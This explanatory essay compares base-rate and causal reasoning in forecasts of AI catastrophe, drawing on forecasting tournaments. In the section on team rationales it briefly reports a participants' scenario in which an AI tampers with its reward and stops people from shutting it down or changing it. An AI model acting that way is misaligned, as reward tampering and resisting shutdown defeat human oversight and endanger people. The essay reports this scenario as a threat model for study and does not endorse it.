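# Base rates, inside-view arguments and estimates of AI catastrophe

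## What are base rates and inside-view arguments?

Forecasters who start from how often similar events have happened tend to give a low probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, while people who reason from how AI might cause one tend to give a higher probability. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median generalist forecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

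Psychologists call reasoning from the record of similar cases the *outside view*, and reasoning from the details of the case itself the *inside view*. The terms come from research on why people misjudge their own projects, and the story usually told to illustrate them is about a school textbook.

### The curriculum project

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) report in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that about a year into the work, Kahneman asked everyone to write down how many months the team would need to finish a draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's specialist in curriculum development how long other teams had taken from the same stage. About 40% of the teams the specialist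 could recall had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The specialist also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average in resources and potential.

The team set the forecast aside, carried on, and finished the textbook about eight years later. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the ministry had lost its enthusiasm by then and that nobody ever used the book.

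The other curriculum teams are a *reference class*, a set of cases that a forecaster judges similar to the one in question. A *base rate* is how often an event has occurred among those cases. If *k* of *n* teams gave up, the base rate of giving up is *k*/*n*, here about 40%. A forecaster who predicts from such figures is taking the outside view. The team members took the inside view when they estimated 18 to 30 months. They knew how many chapters they had planned and how long the first two had taken, and they used this to project the rest.

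The specialist had written down an estimate as optimistic as everyone else's. He knew the history of the other teams, but he had not connected it with his own forecast until Kahneman asked. Evidently, a person can know a base rate and still not use it.

Kahneman and Lovallo expected this kind of error because people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique, so they neglect the statistics of the past and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. Kahneman later explained how this went wrong for the textbook. The first chapters were easier than the rest, and the team wrote them when its commitment was probably at its peak. The larger problem was the events that no plan would list, such as divorces, illnesses and crises of coordination with bureaucracies. Each is unlikely, but there are a great many of them. If a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance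 of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster using a reference class doesn't need to think of the mishaps in advance, because the other teams had mishaps too and their completion times already include the delay.

Kahneman and Lovallo concluded that, provided people use the two methods equally well, a forecast from the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) reproduces a passage in which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers quote this conclusion and extend the warning beyond project plans to scenarios of every kind. Once people start building a detailed story, they easily find support for far-fetched predictions, and the further they build the case for an outcome with a low base rate, the more they risk overconfidence. Robin Hanson, an economist, then asked whether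 people expect too much technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking up how long similar innovations have taken. A skeptic can ask much the same question about a detailed account of how AI kills everyone.

Kahneman himself wrote that the accuracy of the outside-view forecast in the famous curriculum story was surely a fluke and should not count as evidence for the method. He argued more generally that the outside view will show roughly where the answer lies if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Choosing one properly is easy for textbooks but much harder for AI systems more capable than people, because nobody has a record of earlier ones.

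### Superforecasters

Kahneman called the base rate a baseline prediction, the one to make when all you know about a case is its category, and he treated it as an anchor for further adjustment. If you have to guess a woman's height and know only that she lives in New York City, you should guess the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high-school basketball team, you should guess higher. In the textbook example, the forecast should have been slightly worse than the baseline because the specialist had a low opinion of the textbook team. *The outside view*, a set of teaching notes, describes the simplest reference-class forecast as one with no adjustment, in which the estimate for a project equals the typical outcome of similar projects. Planners have used reference-class forecasts for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail.

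Tetlock, who later studied forecasting tournaments, also advises forecasters to begin with the outside view and then adjust for what is particular to the case. The people who do best in such tournaments are called *superforecasters*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) defines them as generalists who have shown they can do well in short-term tournaments, and contrasts them with subject-matter experts, who typically work on a topic in a university department, research lab or think tank.

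Superforecasters are generalists, so they may know little about AI. One participant in a later Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, asked to forecast the price of computing power, warned the others that the question was completely outside his or her expertise. Superforecasters also earn the title on short-range questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 looks more than a hundred times as far ahead. Even on shorter questions, FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and specialists in this field about equally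 accurate.

Most forecasters use both base rates and inside-view arguments, so "superforecaster" should not be treated as another word for someone who relies on base rates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), teams wrote *rationales*, the reasons behind their members' probabilities, and Hadshar's summary of them includes both kinds of argument. Teams explaining low estimates cited the poor track record of past forecasts about advanced AI, which is a base-rate argument. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, since millions of people live in very remote places and an AI system would have little incentive to make the effort to reach them. This second argument is an inside view because it is about mechanism, as is a scenario involving engineered viruses.

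The same mixture appeared in 2023, when FRI brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 people concerned about it. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from a different historical pattern: the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans appeared. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about the base rate of such extinctions. Both groups therefore had comparison cases, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that they differed in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants were more willing to put weight on these arguments, while the skeptics tended to doubt that they help forecast the future.

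### What the "outside view" has come to mean

The two terms are now used in ways far removed from the textbook project. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, lists two further uses. Some people contrast the opinion they reach alone with the opinion they hold after taking account of what others think. Others mean the first-person and third-person perspectives on a problem. The entry also records a 2021 proposal to stop using the terms altogether, "Taboo 'Outside View'", by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress.

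Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call the outside view. They included forecasting from a reference class, extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys or markets, blending several models by gut feeling, and shifting an estimate to offset a suspected bias. People also used the term for setting a prior, or starting probability, by raw intuition, and for simply distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. His list for the inside view was just as mixed, and one well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of the uses he heard involved a reference class.

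Besides finding the term vague, Kokotajlo objected to how people used the evidence behind it. Psychologists had shown that reference classes improve forecasts in certain circumstances, and people were using that evidence to lend credibility to practices nobody had tested in the same way. For example, someone who suspects that their friends are biased toward expecting advanced AI soon might move their own date later "on the outside view". They choose the size of the shift by intuition, and they haven't looked for biases in the other direction or consulted a reference class, which was Kahneman's remedy for bias. Kokotajlo thought each practice had its place, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

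The researcher Ben Garfinkel disagreed. In his experience, people who invoke an outside view usually make clear which one they mean, and most of the items on Kokotajlo's list are still statistical reasoning from past cases. For example, extending a twenty-year trend by another five years relies on the fact that trends that old typically continue, and deferring to a survey of experts relies on the fact that experts are typically more accurate than amateurs. Garfinkel preferred the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because any case belongs to many reference classes.

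He also gave the example of an argument that AI systems had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the processing power of insect brains, so human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers match the human brain. Garfinkel looked at earlier cases where capable people had formed the same impression of the AI of their day. The roboticist Hans Moravec had done so around 1990, and Rodney Brooks had built a research program on the idea of starting from insect-like machines. This reference class consists of judgments about AI, and their history suggests that people form them easily. Garfinkel accepted that careful measurement of what today's systems can do would make the older cases less relevant.

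Garfinkel's reply works for any practice that you can restate as a frequency. "Experts usually beat amateurs" is a claim about a record that anyone can check. "This sounds like science fiction" becomes such a claim only when somebody counts how often claims that sounded like science fiction came true. A prior taken from raw intuition has no count behind it. Kokotajlo is right that these practices deserve different names, even if Garfinkel is right that more of them rest on past cases than the list suggests.

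From here on, *outside view* means forecasting from a reference class that the forecaster can name, and *inside view* means forecasting from the particulars of the case and a causal account of how it will unfold. Deference, intuitive priors and distrust of strange claims are separate from both. The difference between a reference class and an analogy is one of degree. The curriculum teams were doing nearly the same job as Kahneman's team, whereas extinct mammals resemble humanity in the age of AI only in certain respects, so an inference from them needs more defense.

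### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A probability of "AI catastrophe" also depends on what counts as one. The main sources use four definitions.

| Outcome | Definition | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | The XPT, 2022 |
| Extinction | Humanity goes extinct, or the global population falls below 5,000 | The XPT, 2022 |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity goes extinct; or, beginning before 2100 and continuously for at least a million years, annual world GDP stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below 1 million | FRI's 2023 study |
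| Existential catastrophe (broad sense) | "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" | The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020) |

These thresholds are far apart. Under the XPT's definition, a catastrophe starts at roughly 800 million deaths, out of about eight billion people alive, and the survivors might rebuild within a few generations. The 2023 definition excludes any collapse from which people recover, even if recovery takes a hundred thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked a separate question about AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years. Both groups thought this was more likely than an existential catastrophe, though their estimates still differed widely.

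Ord's definition covers outcomes that FRI's definitions leave out. Suppose AI systems permanently seized control of the world, kept the economy growing and let several billion people live on without any say in their future. That could well be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition, but it would not meet any of FRI's three definitions. A forecaster who thinks this is the most likely disaster could, without contradiction, give a low probability under FRI's definitions and a high one under Ord's. Ord's deadline is also later, 2120 rather than 2100.

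FRI also changed its own wording. Its 2023 question covers permanent collapse as well as extinction, so someone who gave a higher figure in 2023 than they gave for extinction in 2022 may not have become more worried.

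## How did estimates and reasons differ in the 2022 tournament?

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar swaps these two numbers, but also reports forecasts about AI from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 superforecasters. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. "AI experts" below means the 29 or 30 AI specialists who answered the questions about AI.

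### How the tournament worked

Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist who is FRI's research director, planned the tournament in 2021. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said they had looked for a systematic survey of what large numbers of people thought about existential risks and hadn't found one. Many people cited the figures in Ord's *The Precipice*, but those were one philosopher's estimates. Definitions of AI risk in earlier estimates also ranged from people finding AI annoying to human extinction, so FRI spent about six months writing its own.

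The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost. They wrote rationales at every stage, and Karger put the total at more than five million words.

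The organizers wanted participants to persuade each other as well as to forecast. Participants voted for the teammates who gave the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners. A superforecaster who thought the AI experts were badly wrong could therefore earn money by explaining why.

Forecasting closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants were impressed by AI systems like GPT-3 and PaLM, two early large language models, and their forecasts don't reflect anything later.

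### Scoring forecasts about the year 2100

A persuasive argument can be wrong, so FRI also needed to reward accuracy. It could score questions that resolved within two years by waiting for the outcomes, but it could not score forecasts about 2100 that way in time to pay participants. For questions about years after 2030, FRI used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. Participants scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts.

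*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper that predates the tournament, describes this as a method that challenges top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. The reasoning is roughly that if you think hard work leads people toward the truth, your best guess at the median forecast of a capable, hard-working group is your own best estimate of the truth. The reasoning fails if you think the group shares a mistake. An expert who is sure that superforecasters misunderstand AI gets the best score by accurately predicting their mistaken forecast.

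In both groups, people with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, and the top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is a reason to trust the lower figures if reciprocal scores track accuracy over decades, but nobody knows whether they do, and the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so they may have scored higher because they already knew each other's views.

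Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people with strong views about the danger of AI overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. This error lowers a person's reciprocal score whether or not they are right about AI. These participants also gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Karger and colleagues took this as a sign that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts won't be tested soon. The pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

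### The estimates for AI

The medians at the end of the tournament were as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (population below 5,000) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

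The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe by then is between five and six times as high. The ratio for extinction is much larger at the earlier dates, about 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. You would expect this if superforecasters thought the danger was further off as well as smaller. I wouldn't rely heavily on the 2030 ratio, though, because there is very little evidence that anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance.

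Whether the ratio or the difference between the estimates matters more depends on what the forecast is for. If someone multiplies the probability of extinction by the harm it would cause, the result is eight times larger with the experts' figure than with the superforecasters'. The difference matters more to someone who wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below 5%, because the superforecasters' estimate of 2% is under that limit and the experts' 12% is over it.

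The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, although they thought nuclear weapons were more likely to cause a catastrophe. When FRI asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts. In the private forecasts of the first stage, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. The gap then shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, mostly because the experts lowered their estimates, but their figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he didn't put much weight on even this change. The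 usual significance test assumes that forecasts are independent, which these weren't, and that summer's news might have influenced the experts as much as their opponents did.

### Does the gap widen where base rates are scarce?

If superforecasters give low figures because they rely on base rates, you might expect them to agree with experts about dangers with a good historical record and to disagree more as the record gets thinner. FRI asked about several causes of extinction, which allows a rough check. The experts in each row are specialists in that field, except for natural disasters, which FRI did not treat as a separate field.

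| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural events such as asteroid impacts | 0.0043% | 0.004% | About 1 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | About 7 |
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | About 8 |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | About 84 |

As predicted, the two groups gave almost the same answer about natural events such as large asteroid impacts, whose frequency scientists can estimate from millions of years of evidence. Karger called this one of his favorite findings because it counts against the idea that experts give higher numbers for everything.

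The other rows fit less well. The world has had nuclear weapons for almost eighty years and has never had an AI more capable than people, but the ratios for the two are nearly the same. Pathogens have killed enormous numbers of people throughout history, yet their ratio is the widest. That figure is weak evidence, since it comes from only seven experts. FRI also collected it in a survey without rationales or discussion, for fear that participants might spread dangerous information.

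The nuclear record was hard to use as a base rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post on nuclear risk, most forecasters who looked for a base rate of nuclear catastrophe chose zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gives one or two events in 77 years. Some of them then excluded the Second World War as exceptional, which returned the rate to zero. One team found that the choice changed its estimates by a factor of ten or more.

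Some of the forecasters who started from zero used the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut: if something hasn't happened in *n* years, the upper limit on its yearly probability is about 3/*n*. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, the limit is about 4% a year. At that rate a catastrophe before 2100 would be almost certain, so the 77-year record rules out very little.

Pandemics have a longer record. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological forecasts with FRI, reports that teams most often put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%. Over the rest of the century, that comes to 20% to 24%. Most forecasters then went lower, and teams cited vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance. This is the standard method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it. But it only gives the chance that more than 1% of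 people die, and estimating the chance of extinction also requires a theory about what a worse pathogen could do.

The groups may have disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4% and nuclear experts put it at 8%, a factor of two, compared with a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed less about the chance of a nuclear conflict than about nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from the explosions might cause, which nobody has been able to test models of. In biology, too, the groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons but very different ones for extinction.

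The gap doesn't grow steadily from one field to the next as records get scarcer, so the simple version of the prediction fails. The figures better fit a narrower claim that people agree when the record contains the event itself or something close to it, and disagree when they need a theory to get from recorded events to the one in question. With AI, they need a theory even for a catastrophe, and their estimates of that risk already differ widely. With only four causes and a few small groups of experts, the evidence can't settle whether the narrower claim is right.

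The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher figures for AI risk also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. This would be hard to explain if the disagreement came only from facts about AI.

### What the teams wrote

Each team summarized the arguments its members had made about AI, and FRI staff condensed the summaries. Some participants wrote much more than others, and the summaries leave out reasons that influenced participants but that they never wrote down. The recorded reasons fall into three kinds: appeals to past cases, distrust of theory and experts, and specific claims about AI.

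Both sides cited past cases. Teams explaining low figures cited failed predictions, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Teams explaining high figures pointed to decades of successful AI research with no clear sign of slowing. One of them cited a forecasting contest in which people had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one benchmark related to safety. A forecaster who wants to use past predictions as evidence has to decide whether the relevant record is that of enthusiasts who expected too much or forecasters who expected too little.

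Distrust of theory came mostly from forecasters with low estimates. One team wrote that the predictions of AI experts and enthusiasts had erred toward "extreme optimism" about progress, and that people should be skeptical of all expert forecasts. Members of another team argued against giving much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, because they thought he was overconfident and had a record of wrong predictions. Karger described an exchange in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. They argued without reaching agreement. The superforecaster had a point, since repeating Ord's number adds nothing to Ord's reasons for it, but rejecting the number doesn't address those reasons.

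A participant on the high side applied the same distrust to claims that general AI was still far away. This person argued that, given how many recent AI results had surprised researchers, you would need to be very confident in your own model of general intelligence to make such a claim.

Most of the reasons were specific claims about AI. Hadshar lists thirteen main arguments for low estimates, and only one of them, the poor record of past forecasts, is plainly an argument from past cases. Several of the others concern whether advanced AI will arrive at all. Some forecasters thought that researchers would need new breakthroughs because making existing models larger would stop producing gains. Others expected governments, protesters and criminals to slow AI development by attacking AI systems, for example by corrupting their training data.

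Other arguments concern what an AI system could do and would want to do. One team supported the point about remote populations by noting that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Either group alone would keep humanity above the threshold of 5,000. Another team compared such people to raccoons, which an AI system would have no reason to exterminate. Forecasters also expected people to fight back, and some thought an AI system that needed resources would find more in space.

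Most of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction was already present in their estimates of a catastrophe, in which AI kills a tenth of humanity. The difficulty of killing everyone is a good reason to think extinction less likely than catastrophe, but it explains little of the gap because both groups allowed for it by similar amounts. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe was between five and six times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought it was four times as likely.

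The arguments for high estimates were mostly causal stories. In one, an AI system trained to earn a reward finds that it can get more by tampering with the way people deliver the reward. The system would foresee that people who noticed would want to shut it down or change it, and it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Other teams imagined extinction as a side effect, for example if a system reduced the oxygen in the atmosphere to keep metal from corroding. Several mentioned engineered viruses, nuclear war or AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. One team added that a single careless developer would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

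The sides also disagreed about what people would do. Forecasters with low estimates expected governments to regulate AI and militaries to keep a person involved in any dangerous decision. Those with high estimates replied that people would hand over control because AI was more efficient, and that militaries wanted to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. A person could reach either prediction by thinking about how societies have handled earlier technologies.

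How often an argument appears in the rationales doesn't measure how much it mattered. A forecaster might start from a tiny probability because nothing like this has ever happened, mention that in one line, and then spend three paragraphs on other arguments. Still, judging by the rationales, the forecasters with low estimates don't seem to have relied on base rates alone.

### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

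Many of the arguments for low figures were about whether advanced AI would arrive, so they don't show what superforecasters thought would happen if it did. After the tournament, FRI asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the probability of human extinction. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or that transform the world to a comparable degree.

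When asked to assume that AGI would arrive in time, the 78 superforecasters who replied gave a median probability of 1% for human extinction by 2100. Their median in the tournament, without that assumption, had been 0.225%. The median among the AI experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times as high as the superforecasters', and with the assumption it was six times as high. Doubt about whether AGI would arrive in time therefore accounts for only a modest part of the gap between the groups.

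The increase may be partly due to a difference in wording. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the later survey asked about human extinction without naming a cause. Superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% in the tournament. If they read the survey question literally, telling them to assume AGI may have changed their estimates very little.

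Other answers also suggest that the groups disagreed more about AI's consequences than about its capabilities. Superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, and experts expected this by 2038. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger thought this was an important clue to the disagreement about risk. Superforecasters could accept that AI would become very capable and still expect the world to adapt to it gradually, with regulation along the way.

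### What participants remembered

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, later recalled that many of the other superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could see why, since someone who followed AI through headlines would have seen 75 years of exaggeration, with the big breakthrough always predicted to be about thirty years away. McCluskey thought the field had recently switched from overstating its progress to understating it, but he couldn't get the others to look closely enough to see why.

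McCluskey's story is the clearest account of base-rate reasoning in the tournament. The superforecasters in it classed the AI of 2022 with earlier AI booms and expected it to end the same way. McCluskey replied that the details of this case were different. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become.

One person thought it a great mystery how an AI system could understand cause and effect. McCluskey persuaded them that the problem might be solvable by pointing to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation. McCluskey suspected the person had similar doubts that never came up. He also saw little sign that superforecasters or experts knew much about the subject that he didn't, and wondered whether most of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the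 blind".

He also blamed the format. The discussion covered 59 questions and lasted nearly three months, although it had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

Other participants complained that there was hardly any discussion. One commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Their dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls because they had never had a really productive argument in a comment thread. A reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

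The harshest accounts appeared in the comments on "The Extinction Tournament", a 2023 post by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One participant said that only about a third of their team had joined the discussion, and that one member thought humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right. But a third commenter thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after some of the critics had stopped paying attention.

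The participant with the inactive team also believed that FRI had counted him or her as a superforecaster without good reason. The participant may have been mistaken, because Williams describes a stricter procedure in which superforecasters had either received the label in a 2015 study or been top performers in later tournaments. A few absurd answers wouldn't have changed the results much, because FRI reported medians.

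Each of these people saw only one or a few teams, and those who wrote about it afterwards may have been unusually frustrated or unusually interested in AI. We can't learn from their memories how common empty discussions were, or why the typical superforecaster chose 0.38%. But their accounts are a reason to be cautious about interpreting the lack of agreement at the end, because if many participants never read the other side's arguments, their failure to change their minds is weak evidence about whether those arguments were good.

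Limited engagement can't fully explain why the two sides continued to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. In its smaller 2023 study, 22 people had much more time to argue about AI alone, and the two sides still ended far apart.

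## How does each way of reasoning arrive at its number?

Rosenberg and colleagues report that at the end of FRI's 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Simple mathematics can produce either figure. A forecaster who starts from the record of human survival gets a small number in one line of arithmetic, while one who lists the steps to a disaster can get a small or large number, depending on how the steps combine.

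### A base rate for human extinction

Our species has existed for 200,000 to 300,000 years, or 2,000 to 3,000 centuries, without going extinct, so the plain base rate of extinction is zero. A forecaster can't use zero, because it would mean that anything that hasn't happened yet never will. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *rule of succession*, from the eighteenth century, avoids this problem. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule gives the probability that it will happen on the next trial as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For an event that has never happened, this is 1/(*n* + 2). After 2,000 centuries of survival, the rule gives a chance of extinction in the next century of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%. After 3,000, it gives about 0.03%.

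To derive the rule, suppose that every century carries the same unknown probability *p* of extinction, and that before looking at the record you think every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* centuries in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long record of survival makes large values of *p* very unlikely. The forecast is the average of *p*, with each value weighted by how well it fits the record:

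∫ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* ÷ ∫ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

With no record, the rule gives 50%, which is a strange estimate for extinction, but with thousands of centuries of evidence the starting point hardly matters. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on values of *p* near 0 and 1, and using it only halves the answer. Counting in years instead of centuries also makes almost no difference.

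The length of the record matters much more. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, Laplace's assumptions give a chance of *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1) that it will happen in the next *m* years. The tournament forecasters had a record of 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, which gives a 50% chance of one in the 78 years to 2100. The superforecasters' estimate was 4%. The same rule gives a very low chance of extinction and a high chance of nuclear catastrophe because the record without extinction is thousands of times longer.

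The human survival record may also understate natural dangers, because anyone alive to look back will find an unbroken run of survival, however dangerous the past was. Other species provide a rough check. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century, so the human record probably doesn't understate natural dangers by much.

The estimate depends mostly on the assumption that the coming century will resemble past ones. None of those 2,000 to 3,000 centuries contained an AI system more capable than people, and all but the last few passed without modern industry. The record mostly measures how well humans survive volcanoes, asteroids, diseases and violence from other humans. It is good evidence about those dangers, but it only shows how safe a century is without AI. Tournament participants put the risk from natural events even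 lower, at about 0.004% by 2100.

### Adjusting for AI

Few forecasters would stop at the Laplace figure of 0.04%. The simplest adjustment is to multiply it. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI is about ten times that figure, and the AI experts' 3% is about 75 times. But forecasters need another source for the multiplier, because they can't derive it from a record without AI.

A forecaster could instead give the past less weight. If each past century provides only a hundredth as much evidence about the next one as a similar century would, 2,000 to 3,000 centuries count as 20 to 30 trials, and Laplace's rule gives 3% to 4.5%. If only the two most recent centuries count, the rule gives 25%. A forecaster can therefore reach the AI experts' estimate using only Laplace's rule and the assumption that the distant past has little relevance.

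The clearest method is to separate the futures with advanced AI from those without it. Let *b* be the risk in an ordinary century, *q* the probability that advanced AI arrives in time to matter, and *r* the risk if it does. The total is then

(1 − *q*)*b* + *qr*

Suppose *b* is 0.04%, *q* is 40% and *r* is 1%. The total is 0.42%, close to the superforecasters' figure. If *r* is 10%, the total is about 4%. In both cases the survival record contributes only 0.024 percentage points. Once a forecaster gives advanced AI a serious chance of arriving, nearly the whole total comes from *r*. The survival record can't supply *r*, so the forecaster has to estimate it from a causal account of what AI would do or from a different reference class, such as earlier technologies or earlier encounters between species.

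The starting point may still influence how people choose *r*. Someone who raises their estimate tenfold, from 0.04% to 0.4%, may feel they have taken AI very seriously. Someone who lowers theirs from 50% to 5% has made an equally large concession in the other direction.

Some forecasters would reject the separation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey of experts and superforecasters, some respondents thought AI would be involved in so many routes to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Respondents who attributed a smaller share of the total risk to AI considered the main dangers from other sources substantial in their own right. If AI makes engineered pandemics or wars more likely, *b* doesn't stay at its historical level, and a forecaster has to decide which of the extra deaths to attribute to AI.

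### Four safeguards

A forecaster who works step by step needs a probability for each step and must know how the steps combine. For example, there might be four safeguards against a dangerous AI system: training that gives it acceptable goals, tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and authorities able to shut it down. Each might have a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others.

If each of four safeguards has an independent 30% chance of failing, the risk of disaster is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, when all four must fail, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, when one failure is enough. Two people who agree on how reliable every safeguard is could therefore give risk estimates that differ by a factor of more than 90, because they disagree about how many failures a disaster requires.

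A participant in the 2023 study named these two patterns *default-success* and *default-failure* reasoning. People who use default-success reasoning assume a good outcome unless many things go wrong, so each new condition they think of lowers their estimate of the chance of disaster. Those who use default-failure reasoning assume a bad outcome unless many things go right, so they see each new condition as another task that humanity could fail at.

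In intermediate cases, two or three failures would be enough. Independence is a strong assumption too, because safeguards can fail for the same reason. A race between companies, for example, might lead to careless training, rushed tests and political pressure not to shut anything down. Suppose such a race has a 25% chance of happening, and each safeguard fails 90% of the time if it does and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The average failure rate is still 30%, but the results change a great deal.

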